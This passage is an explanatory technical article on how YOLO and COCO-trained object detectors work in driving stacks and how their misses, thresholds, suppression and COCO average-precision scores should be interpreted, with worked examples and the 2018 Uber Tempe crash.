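# Testing YOLO and COCO-trained object detectors for driving in simulation

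## What an object detector does in a driving system

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, one for each object it finds. Each box has a class (the kind of object, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign") and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn from labelled images. Automated cars use detectors to find road users, traffic lights and signs in camera images. The best-known fast detectors belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Training usually starts with COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs.

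Engineers test these detectors both on real roads and on images from a driving simulator. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how the driving system uses the boxes that the detector returns.

### From camera frame to brake pedal

An object detector is one part of a driving stack, the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. For more than two decades, most developers built the stack from separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists them in order as sensing, mapping and localisation, perception, prediction, planning, and control. Each module passes its results to the next through a fixed interface, so engineers can debug or replace one without changing the others.

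Autoware, an open-source stack, documents these interfaces, so a reader can follow a single camera frame through the whole system. In this example, a car has cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light), and a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of it.

The system corrects the camera frame for lens distortion and then passes it to the detector. Autoware's *Perception component design* describes a 2D detector, built on the YOLO-type network YOLOX, that marks vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles in the image. The detector processes each frame separately. Its output for a pedestrian is a rectangle in pixel coordinates, a class and a score.

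A rectangle in a picture gives a direction but no distance. The distance comes from fusion, the combining of several sensors. In the camera-lidar setup that Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes, the software strips the ground out of the lidar's cloud of points, groups the remaining points into clusters, and gives each cluster the class of the camera box into which it falls. The pedestrian now has a position in metres as well as a label. (Not every setup works this way. By default Autoware 2.0.0 recognises road users from lidar alone and uses YOLOX only to locate traffic lights.)

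Tracking links detections across time. The tracker receives detections on up to 12 channels, one for each kind of detector, and does much of the fusion by combining lidar, camera-lidar and radar detections of the same person into one track. For each batch of detections, the tracker moves its existing tracks forward to the current time, matches detections to tracks, updates the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and starts new ones from unmatched detections. Every track has an ID and an estimated velocity. With default settings, the tracker publishes its tracks ten times a second, and a track can continue through a short gap in one detector's output.

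Prediction receives the tracks and a map of the lanes, and computes where each object may go. It outputs much more than a box for each object. The message format in Autoware's interface page *Perception* has fields for the probability that the object exists, its class (with a separate probability), position, velocity, acceleration and shape, and a set of possible paths with a confidence for each.

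The planner receives this message together with the state of the traffic lights, a grid map that marks blind spots, and the raw obstacle points from the lidar. Autoware's *Planning* says those points have no shape or velocity information. The planner returns a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. If one of the pedestrian's predicted paths crosses the car's lane, the trajectory should bring the car to a stop before that point. Control, the last stage, receives the trajectory and computes a steering angle and a target acceleration. An adapter then uses a table for that particular vehicle to look up how far to press the brake pedal. Autoware's *Control component design* also includes a separate emergency-braking check at this stage.

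Errors can compound as they pass from one module to the next, which *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the known weaknesses of modular stacks. But other parts of the system can also make up for an error. If the camera detector misses the pedestrian, the lidar points on her body may still reach the planner as an unidentified obstacle. The car may then still brake, though perhaps later than it would have if the planner had a predicted path for her.

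A car can also hit a person whom its system detected early. On 18 March 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 110 metres away at 44 mph. The system first classified her as "vehicle" from radar. From lidar, it then classified her as "other", switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, and then changed to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed, and without a history it mostly predicted that the object would stay where it was. The predicted path did not put her squarely in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose job was to step in, had been looking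 down for most of the preceding six seconds.

A test that checked only whether the system had detected something at that spot would have passed it from the first moment. The labels in Tempe came from radar and lidar, but a camera detector whose classes change from frame to frame could cause the same problem in a stack built like Uber's. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

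Some driving software has no such chain. *MoDitector* (2025) cites Openpilot as an example of an end-to-end system, in which one network receives sensor data and directly outputs driving commands. Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, and Nebot and Berrio Perez think it is becoming the dominant commercial strategy. Such a network does not have to produce boxes, and if it does not, there is no detector to test by itself. Detector tests therefore apply mainly to modular stacks and to hybrids that keep an explicit list of objects.

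### Scoring the boxes

Scoring a detector requires the ground truth, the correct boxes and classes for each image. The usual measure of how well a returned box fits a true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.60.

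A common rule accepts a box if its class is right and its IoU is above 0.5. A real object for which the detector returns no acceptable box is a miss, or false negative. A box where no such object exists is a false alarm, or false positive. If two boxes match the same pedestrian, the better one counts as correct and the other as a false alarm. Under a stricter limit of 0.75, the shifted box in the example would fail, producing both a miss and a false alarm, although most people looking at the picture would say the detector had found the pedestrian.

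Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. If a set of images contains 10 pedestrians and the detector returns 9 boxes, 8 of them correct, it has missed two pedestrians and raised one false alarm. Its recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and its precision is 8/9, or about 0.89.

These numbers hold for only one confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. Engineers can choose any threshold. The table continues the example with invented but typical counts, assuming the result above came from a threshold of 0.5.

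| Threshold | Boxes returned | Correct | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 recovers one pedestrian at the price of four more false alarms. Raising it to 0.8 removes the last false alarm and loses two people. The tenth pedestrian stays missing even at 0.2, and if the network produced no box for her at any score, no threshold will bring her back. (Average precision, the figure that most benchmark tables report, condenses the whole range of thresholds into one number.)

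A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the box is right only if somebody has calibrated the detector, which means checking the scores against how often boxes with those scores are correct and adjusting them to match. Thresholds in use can look low. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) discarded stop-sign detections only below 0.20. Autoware uses 0.35 for its main lidar detector and 0.2 for one that works from cameras alone. Its designers had planned a high threshold for camera-only detections to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

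The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. A false alarm can make a car brake for nothing, which is known as phantom braking. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a miss is the more critical error, because the car may fail to react to an actual hazard. Guarding against false alarms can make misses worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would set off violent manoeuvres, so they made the software hold back its braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. According to the NTSB timeline of the Tempe crash, that second ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The threshold also depends on the rest of the stack. A stack that waits for a box to persist over several frames can use a lower threshold than one that brakes on the first box.

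### Conditions and kinds of test

A recall of 0.80 means little unless the reader knows where and when the pictures come from. The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving system is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which its developers intend it to operate. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, reported that the draft regulations required manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

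Uber's ODD for Tempe, for example, allowed the car to drive itself only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways. It allowed most weather except heavy rain and snow, and any lighting conditions. The crash fell inside the ODD because it happened on a mapped route below 45 mph, at night on a dry road with street lighting.

In an open-loop test, engineers run the detector on a fixed set of images and score the boxes it returns, which have no effect on later images. In a closed-loop test, the detector's output is used to drive the simulated vehicle (the ego vehicle), so it affects later images. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car keeps its speed and she appears closer and larger in the next frame. The detector may find her then, but possibly too late for the car to avoid her.

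Open-loop tests need few resources and isolate the detector's errors, but they count a harmless one-frame gap in detection the same as a gap that leads to a collision. Closed-loop tests show the consequences, but when a test ends badly, the fault may lie in the tracker or the planner, and someone has to trace it. Some studies combine the two approaches. Fontan-Costas, Diaz-Cacho and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Architecture Design for Autonomous Driving Racing in Controlled Environments*, built a driverless student racing car with a YOLO detector for traffic cones. They evaluated the sensors on real data, then injected realistic sensor errors into a simulation of the whole system to see how the car would perform.

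### Why engineers use simulated images

The scenes that matter most for safety are rare on the road. A fleet may drive for a very long time before it encounters a child running out from behind a van in low sun, and nobody can stage that scene with a real child. Nebot and Berrio Perez say a central reason for using simulation in training and testing is that it supplies situations that would be difficult, slow or unsafe to capture at scale.

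Simulated images also come with exact ground truth. The simulator places each pedestrian in the scene, so it can output the correct bounding box without hand labelling, even when fog hides most of the person. Engineers can render the same scene again with only one thing changed, such as the height of the sun, which is impossible in a road test.

Vassilev and colleagues ran several COCO-trained detectors, including two YOLO versions, on stop-sign scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, while varying the weather, the time of day and what stood in front of the sign. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, reduced performance most. They value simulation because it is fast and controlled, but they hold that simulated data alone is not enough for training in high-risk settings. They also checked their findings qualitatively against recordings from a real test vehicle.

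It is hard to tell from a detector's failure on a simulated image how a real vehicle would behave. Suppose the detector returns no box for a pedestrian in simulated fog. The fog may not look like real fog, which is part of the sim-to-real gap. The detector may also fail in real fog, but the car's lidar would have detected the pedestrian. The fog may be thicker than any in the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. Or a real car in real fog might have hit the pedestrian.

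## How a YOLO detector turns an image into boxes

A detector can lose a pedestrian at several steps between the camera frame and the final list of boxes, and the fix depends on which one. The original 2015 YOLO network is the easiest version to follow. Later versions changed almost every part but kept the basic idea.

### The original design

Before YOLO, most detectors ran a classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, on many parts of the image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced a single network that instead processes the whole image once and outputs all the boxes together.

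The software resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels. The network then passes it through 24 convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image to pick out patterns, and two more layers that combine the results. The output is a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each covering 64 × 64 pixels of the resized image. Only the cell that contains an object's centre should report that object.

Each cell outputs 30 numbers. Ten of them describe two boxes, five each: the horizontal and vertical position of the centre, the width, the height and a confidence. The other 20 are class probabilities that both boxes share, one for each class in PASCAL VOC, the photo collection that Redmon and colleagues used. The full output is therefore 7 × 7 × 30, or 1,470 numbers, and contains 98 boxes.

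The confidence should be zero if the cell is empty, and otherwise equal the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. To get the final score of a box, the software multiplies its confidence by a class probability:

score = P(class, given an object) × P(object) × IoU

A low score can therefore reflect doubt about whether an object is there, what it is, or where its edges are. Suppose a box has a confidence of 0.7 and its cell gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6. The score is their product, 0.42, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard the box even though the network has detected something there with fair confidence.

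Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the truth. YOLO's loss adds up squared errors in five parts:

loss = 5 × (centre error + size error) + confidence error for boxes matched to an object + 0.5 × confidence error for boxes with no object + class error

The weights are there because most cells are empty. In a picture with three objects, at least 46 of the 49 cells contain no object's centre, and all of them push the confidence towards zero. Redmon and colleagues found that these cells could overpower the few with objects and make training unstable. They also computed the size error from the square roots of width and height, so that the same error adds more to the loss for a small box than for a large one. A prediction 10 pixels too wide adds about eight times as much for a 20-pixel box as for a 200-pixel one.

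For each object, training corrects the position and size of only whichever of the cell's two boxes already fits better, so the two boxes come to specialise in different sizes and shapes.

If three pedestrians have their centres in one cell, the network can predict boxes for only two of them. If a pedestrian and a bicycle share a cell, they also share its class probabilities, so at least one is likely to get the wrong label. Redmon and colleagues also reported trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, and with objects of unusual proportions. A person lying in the road could fall into the second group if most people in the training photographs are upright.

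### One stage or two

Faster R-CNN, YOLO's main rival in 2015, works in two stages. A small network marks regions that probably contain an object. The detector then cuts out the image features for each region, classifies them and refines the box. YOLO is a one-stage detector because it predicts boxes and classes across the whole image at once, without first searching for regions.

Skipping the region-proposal step made YOLO fast but less accurate. On a Titan X graphics card, YOLO processed 45 frames per second and scored a mean average precision (mAP, the average precision averaged over the classes) of 63.4 on PASCAL VOC 2007. In the YOLO paper's tests, the most accurate version of Faster R-CNN scored 73.2 but processed only 7 frames per second.

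The designs also made different mistakes. Most of YOLO's errors were boxes with the right class but slightly the wrong position. Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, placed its boxes more accurately, but 13.6% of its top detections contained no object at all, almost three times YOLO's rate. Redmon and colleagues attribute YOLO's lower rate to its use of the whole image for every box, whereas Fast R-CNN classifies one region at a time.

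"You Only Look Once", the paper that introduced YOLO, also tested the detector on paintings, which is somewhat relevant to testing on artificial images. YOLO's AP for people fell from 59.2 on photographs to 53.3 on works by Picasso. The AP of R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, fell from 54.2 to 10.4, partly because its method of proposing regions suited natural photographs.

The accuracy gap has since narrowed or reversed. Karbouj, Altenbuchner and Krüger (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on the same set of driving images, half of them real and half simulated, and tested both on 500 real images. With 2,000 training images, Faster R-CNN was slightly ahead, with an mAP of 57.1 to YOLOv5's 55.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. With 5,000, YOLOv5 led 62.6 to 58.9, though Faster R-CNN still did better on small, distant objects.

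In the same study, YOLOv5 has a much higher recall than Faster R-CNN with 5,000 images, 55.7% against 41.6%. This comparison is hard to interpret because Faster R-CNN's AP of 58.9 is well above its stated recall, and AP at a given IoU limit cannot exceed the highest recall at that limit. The recall must have been measured at a different IoU limit or confidence threshold, which may also differ between the two detectors.

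Two-stage detectors can also be awkward to install on fast hardware, because the number of regions changes from image to image. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) timed several detectors on an Nvidia T4 card with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up networks. Faster R-CNN could not be converted to the 16-bit format used for the others, so it had to be timed in ordinary, slower software.

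### Anchors, scales and grid points

YOLO's later versions come from several groups, so a higher-numbered version is not always a direct successor to the one before it. A few of the changes between versions affect which objects a detector misses.

YOLOv2 added anchor boxes, which are preset shapes that the network stretches and shifts to fit an object. A tall, narrow anchor suits a pedestrian and a wide one suits a car. An object unlike any of the anchors needs a larger correction, so the detector may fit it badly. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) also trained YOLOv2 on images of varying size, so users could run the same network on small images for speed or on large ones for accuracy.

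YOLOv3 made predictions at several scales. YOLO detectors now usually use three grids, with positions spaced 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. On a 640 × 640 image, these grids have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 positions, or 8,400 in total, compared with 49 in the original YOLO. Two pedestrians are therefore much less likely to fall at the same position.

YOLOX, which Autoware uses for its 2D detector, and YOLOv8 have no anchors. They predict a box directly from each grid point, so nobody has to choose anchor shapes in advance.

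*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on very large objects that YOLOv8 introduced. (Ultralytics is the company behind YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26.) For each side of a box, YOLOv8 computes the distance from the grid point as an average over 16 steps, numbered 0 to 15. On the coarsest grid, each step is 32 pixels, so a side can be at most 480 pixels away and the box at most 960 pixels wide. In a 1,280-pixel image, a truck directly ahead can be wider than that, and the detector cuts its box short. YOLO26 predicts the distances directly instead. Jocher and colleagues trained the same network with and without the old method on 1,280-pixel images, and removing it raised the AP for large objects by 2.2 points.

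### A pedestrian at 80 metres

Small objects are the more common problem. Take a camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle of 60 degrees. Its focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the angle:

960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,663 pixels

An object's height in the image is its real height times the focal length, divided by its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,663 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 80 metres away is 1,663 × 1.7 / 80, or about 35 pixels tall. Many detectors take an input 640 pixels wide, so the software shrinks the image to a third of its width and height. The pedestrian is then about 12 pixels tall and, if she is half a metre wide, about 3.5 pixels across.

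The finest grid has a step of 8 pixels. She is one and a half steps tall but less than half a step wide. The network can still detect her because each grid point uses information from a wider area, but very little of that information comes from her.

The pedestrian's small size also causes a problem in training. Recent YOLO versions assign each labelled object to grid points inside its true box. A box 3.5 pixels wide falls between two columns of the finest grid more than half the time. Jocher and colleagues point out that an object with no grid point inside its box contributes nothing to training. With this camera and a 640-pixel input, a half-metre-wide pedestrian becomes narrower than the grid step at about 35 metres.

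YOLO26 works around this by widening such boxes to 16 pixels, but only while it chooses the grid points. The network still learns to predict the true box. In a test on YOLO11s, the change raised the AP for small objects from 29.0 to 29.6. This is weak evidence that widening helps, because other widths changed the AP by more than that. Widening the boxes to 8 pixels lowered it to 27.7, and widening them to 32 pixels lowered it to 28.3.

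A larger input image helps more. In *GTR*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their detector, GTR-S, at several input sizes. Increasing the input from 640 × 640 to 1,280 × 1,280 pixels raised its AP for small objects from 36.4 to 42.4 and left its AP for large objects almost unchanged. The time per image on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, rose from 1.2 to 2.5 milliseconds. At the larger size, the pedestrian at 80 metres would be about 24 pixels tall.

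The same placement error also lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If the detector places the 3.5-pixel-wide box one pixel too far to the side, the IoU is 0.56. If the error is 1.5 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.40, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

### Duplicate boxes

Several neighbouring grid points usually return a box for the same pedestrian. Most YOLO versions remove the extra boxes with non-maximum suppression (NMS). The software takes the box with the highest score and compares it with the others, usually only those of the same class. In the formula given in an analysis titled *YOLO26* (2026), each of these boxes keeps its score if its IoU with the top box is below a fixed limit, and otherwise its score becomes zero. The software then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

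NMS cannot distinguish two boxes around one person from two boxes around two people. Suppose a man's box is 30 pixels wide and 90 tall, and a woman slightly behind him has a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 1,800 square pixels and together cover 3,600, so their IoU is 0.5. The network gives his box a score of 0.9 and hers 0.8. If the suppression limit is 0.45, NMS deletes her box and the detector reports only one pedestrian.

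A limit of 0.6 would keep both boxes, but it would also keep false alarms, namely any duplicates of the man's box that overlap the best one by less than 0.6. For people half a metre wide, the shift in this example is about 17 centimetres, so one person largely hides the other. Losing the woman's box may do no harm while the two walk together, since the car has to stop for the man anyway. The missing box becomes dangerous if he stops and she walks on.

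YOLOv10 (2024) removed the need for NMS by training two output heads on the same network. One head assigns many grid points to each object, which gives the network plenty of examples to learn from. The other assigns exactly one, so it learns to give a high score to a single position and low scores to its neighbours. Only this one-to-one head runs after training.

YOLO26 has the same two heads, and users can choose between them. By default it runs without NMS and returns at most 300 boxes per image. Jocher and colleagues report that this lowers AP on COCO by 0.6 to 0.8 points, depending on model size.

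Anyone testing YOLO26 should check which head is running. Some software for running networks on small devices lacks an operation that the one-to-one head needs, so the export tool automatically switches to the other head, which uses NMS. A team could therefore test the detector without NMS on a workstation and install it with NMS in the car. Removing NMS also doesn't guarantee that the detector will separate the two pedestrians. The network may still return one box for both, and without NMS there is no suppression limit to adjust.

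### Transformer detectors

DETR, published in 2020, was the first detector to do without both anchors and NMS by using a transformer, a type of network in which every part of the image can exchange information with every other part. It starts with a fixed number of queries, or slots, that can each hold one object. During training, an algorithm pairs slots with true objects so that the total error is as low as possible. Each object gets exactly one slot, and the remaining slots are trained to output "no object".

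*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes the original DETR as generally poor on small objects. Transformers need a lot of computation to process fine detail because attention usually compares every image patch with every other. A 640 × 640 image contains 1,600 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Doubling its width and height gives 6,400 patches and 16 times as many comparisons.

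Later versions need less computation and are more accurate. RT-DETR uses a lighter encoder, the part that processes the image, and starts its slots from the most promising places in the picture. D-FINE adjusts the edges of each box in several rounds. *RF-DETR* (2025) used an automated search to find good network designs, and builds on DINOv2, a large vision network already trained on other images. Feng and colleagues replaced the usual attention in GTR with a running summary that passes across the patches in one direction per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches.

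Jocher and colleagues object that many transformer detectors need large pretrained networks, special operations or a fixed image size, which makes them harder to install on small devices. Their own product competes with these detectors, but the objection is reasonable. Feng and colleagues had to write special processor code to run GTR on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer for vehicles. GTR then took between 2.3 and 8.8 milliseconds per image across detection and five other tasks.

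### Accuracy and speed in 2026

Feng and colleagues timed detectors from many groups on the same RTX 4090, one image at a time, using 16-bit numbers. The table shows some of the largest models. AP is the COCO version, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The extra training column shows whether the detector was also trained on Objects365, another large photo collection.

| Detector | Extra training | AP | AP, small objects | Milliseconds per image (RTX 4090) |
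|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-X | No | 54.4 | 37.0 | 2.5 |
| YOLO11-X | No | 54.7 | 37.7 | 3.7 |
| RT-DETRv2-X | No | 54.3 | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| YOLO26-X | Yes | 56.9 | 41.3 | 3.1 |
| RF-DETR-X | Yes | 58.6 | 40.3 | 3.2 |
| D-FINE-X | Yes | 59.3 | 42.3 | 3.4 |
| GTR-X | Yes | 59.4 | 42.1 | 2.1 |

GTR-X has the highest AP, only 0.1 above D-FINE-X. Among the small models, YOLOv10-S is the fastest at 0.93 milliseconds, while YOLO26-S takes 0.96.

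This ranking contradicts the claim by Jocher and colleagues at Ultralytics that YOLO26 has the best AP in the medium, large and extra-large groups. They use its score with NMS, which is 57.5 for the largest model, while the table uses the score without NMS. That explains only part of the disagreement, because RF-DETR-X, D-FINE-X and GTR-X all score above 57.5. Both papers rank their own detector first. Feng and colleagues measured the speeds themselves but took the other detectors' accuracy figures from an earlier paper that several of them co-wrote.

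The extra training on Objects365 matters a great deal. Without it, GTR-X scores 56.2 AP, which is below YOLO26-X. Differences in AP between detectors may therefore mostly reflect the images they were trained on.

A detector's speed depends heavily on the hardware. YOLO26-X takes 3.1 milliseconds per image on the RTX 4090, 11.8 on a T4 and 526 on an Intel Xeon processor without a graphics card, which is about two images per second. Published times also tend to leave out some of the processing. The times in *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026), for instance, cover only the network, not preparing the image or processing the output.

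That paper also notes that researchers often measure speed with 16-bit numbers and accuracy with 32-bit ones. The mismatch may be harmless. *D-FINE-seg* (2026) tested a small D-FINE model in both formats on photographs of litter. The model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.272 with 32 bits and 0.274 with 16. Switching to 16 bits cut the time on an RTX 5070 Ti from 4.5 to 3.6 milliseconds.

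A detector processing one camera at 30 frames per second has about 33 milliseconds per image. All the detectors in the table take far less time than that on an RTX 4090, although a car's computer may be slower and has to run other tasks too. Any spare time is probably better used for a larger image than for a higher frame rate. GTR-S on a 1,280-pixel image scores 57.0, about the same as YOLO26-X on a 640-pixel image, and takes less time.

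### Where a pedestrian can disappear

When a test records a miss, an engineer can usually find the processing step where it happened by saving the detector's raw output before the software discards any boxes. The table follows the order of processing in a YOLO detector with NMS.

| Step | How the detector loses her | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | She shrinks to a few pixels | She reappears with a larger input image |
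| Network | Nothing in the output corresponds to her | The raw output has no box near her at any score |
| Classification | Her box has the wrong class | A well-placed box carries another label |
| Confidence threshold | Her score is too low | The raw output has a good box below the threshold |
| NMS | A neighbour's box deletes hers | Her box is there before NMS and gone afterwards |
| Limit on boxes | Higher-scoring boxes fill the list | The list has reached its maximum length |
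| Scoring the test | Her box fits too loosely | She counts as found at a lower IoU limit |

The limit on the number of boxes rarely matters on a road, where few scenes contain 300 objects. The problem in the last row comes as much from the measurement as from the detector.

If a detector misses an object because a threshold or suppression limit removed its box, the team can change that setting in minutes, but this will cause more false alarms. If the network returned no box for the object, the team needs a larger image, more training or a different detector.

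Thresholds are not interchangeable between detectors. *D-FINE-seg* compares its own detector with YOLO26 at their default thresholds, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, because the two produce different ranges of scores. Setting both to 0.5 could make YOLO26 appear to miss more objects than it does at its default.

A detector can also lose a pedestrian for a moment and then find them again. Redmon and colleagues note that YOLO processes each image individually, and the other detectors described here do the same when they run on single frames. They keep nothing from earlier frames, so detecting a pedestrian with a score of 0.9 in one frame does not raise the pedestrian's score in the next.

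A person's confidence score changes a little from frame to frame as she moves across the grid, turns, or passes in front of a different background. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and her scores in five consecutive frames are 0.28, 0.26, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.24. The detector reports her in the first, second and fourth frames but not in the other two, an effect engineers call flicker. It happens when small changes in the score cross the threshold.

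A tracker can bridge short gaps, so isolated misses often do little damage. But misses tend to cluster, because fog, low sun or an unusual posture lasts for many frames, and a detector that fails in one of them is likely to fail in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a pedestrian in one frame out of ten would miss her in three given consecutive frames only once in a thousand times.

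## What training on COCO teaches a detector about roads

A detector can report only the classes in its training data. Most YOLO models that engineers download are trained on the 80 classes of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes first released in 2014. Several of these classes are common on roads, but COCO has no class for many other things a driver has to notice.

### Where the photographs and labels came from

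In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe collecting 328,000 photographs, mainly from Flickr, where amateurs share their pictures. A search for "dog" tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car". These searches returned cluttered scenes in which many objects are small, partly hidden or off to one side. The images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average.

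COCO's cluttered scenes prepare a detector well for streets. But people chose to take these pictures, and they rarely do so from the middle of a lane on a rainy night. A car's camera records whatever is ahead of it, including many distant, blurred and badly lit objects.

To choose COCO's classes, the researchers combined an earlier dataset's list with common words for visible things, and asked children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they could see. They voted on the 272 candidates, kept 91, and had objects in 80 of those classes outlined.

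Paid online workers labelled the images in three steps. Eight workers marked which classes each image contained. Eight workers then placed a cross on each object, up to ten per class. Finally, one worker traced the outline of each object, and three to five others checked the tracing. The bounding box is the smallest rectangle that fits around the outline.

COCO used eight workers per image to avoid missing objects. If they work independently and each has at least a 50% chance of noticing an object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. But if each has only a 10% chance of noticing a distant pedestrian, the chance that all eight miss her is 43%. COCO's labels are therefore probably least complete for small, distant people, whom a car needs to detect early.

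Crowds are another weak point. Once workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of one class in an image, they marked the rest as a single "crowd" region, which is left out of the scoring. A COCO score is therefore poor evidence of how well a detector separates people at a busy crossing.

Published figures for COCO's size differ. Lin and colleagues give 2.5 million labelled objects, but they wrote before the second half of the dataset was released. The COCO website now lists 1.5 million objects and 330,000 images, more than 200,000 of them labelled. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, count about 897,000 objects in the 123,000 images of the public training and validation sets, which most teams use.

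### Road objects with and without a class

*Source code for mmdet.datasets.coco*, from MMDetection, an open-source toolkit for training detectors, lists COCO's classes. They cover most road users: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train and truck. Other classes include traffic lights, stop signs, fire hydrants, parking meters, and animals that might stray onto a road, such as dogs, horses, sheep and cows. Most of the remaining classes are food, furniture, household goods and sports equipment.

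| On the road | COCO class | What a COCO-trained detector can report |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Person | A box |
| Cyclist | Person and bicycle | Two boxes, with nothing to link them |
| Traffic light | Traffic light | A box, but not the colour of the light |
| Stop sign | Stop sign | A box |
| Any other traffic sign | None | Nothing, or a wrong class |
| Cone, barrier or debris | None | Nothing, or a wrong class |
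| Smoke or standing water | None | Nothing |

Lin and colleagues had planned a class for street signs but left it out of the 2014 release as "ambiguous and difficult to label". They also labeled only "things", meaning objects that people can tell apart and count, and left out "stuff" without clear boundaries, such as sky, street and grass. COCO has since added 91 stuff classes, but these label areas of pixels, and a standard YOLO detector does not return them.

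COCO has no class for traffic cones, but some of its photographs almost certainly show them, and training treats these unlabelled cones as background. Each one pushes the network's confidence towards zero, as the empty cells did in the original YOLO. The detector learns to ignore cones, so lowering the confidence threshold is unlikely to make it detect them. If it does detect a cone, it has to label it as another class, perhaps fire hydrant.

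### How COCO calculates average precision

COCO's AP, the score used for the rankings in the previous section, is the average of 800 results, one for each of the 80 classes at each of ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For each result, the scoring software sorts the detector's boxes for that class by confidence and computes the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

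A pedestrian's box with an IoU of 0.60, like the shifted one in the first section, counts as correct at three of the ten limits. At the other seven, it counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A detector can therefore raise its AP just by drawing tighter boxes around objects it already finds. For braking, finding one more pedestrian is usually more useful than drawing tighter boxes.

COCO also reports AP separately by object size. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists COCO's small objects as those with an area of less than 32 × 32 pixels and its large ones as those with more than 96 × 96. About 41% of COCO's objects are small.

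Nearly every pedestrian a car must react to is small in this sense. In an image from the previous section's camera, shrunk to 640 pixels wide, the box around a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers less than 1,024 pixels beyond about 16 metres. COCO measures the area inside the person's outline, which is smaller than the box, so the person would count as small even closer than that. A car at 50 km/h covers 16 metres in little more than a second. AP for small objects is therefore more relevant than overall AP, and it is much lower for every detector in the previous section's table.

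COCO's score is an average over 80 classes, and every class has the same weight, however common or important it is. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports 10,777 people in COCO's validation images. That is about 29% of the labelled objects, but the person class has only 1/80 of the weight in the score.

Suppose a new version of a detector gains 2 points of AP on each of COCO's 31 classes of furniture, kitchenware, appliances, electronics and other indoor objects. Its recall for people falls by 5 percentage points at every level of precision and every IoU limit, which lowers the AP for people by 5 points. The other classes stay the same. The overall AP changes by

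(31 × 2 − 5) / 80 ≈ +0.7

The new version appears to be 0.7 points better, which is seven times the gap between GTR-X and D-FINE-X in the previous section's table, but it misses about 540 more of the 10,777 people.

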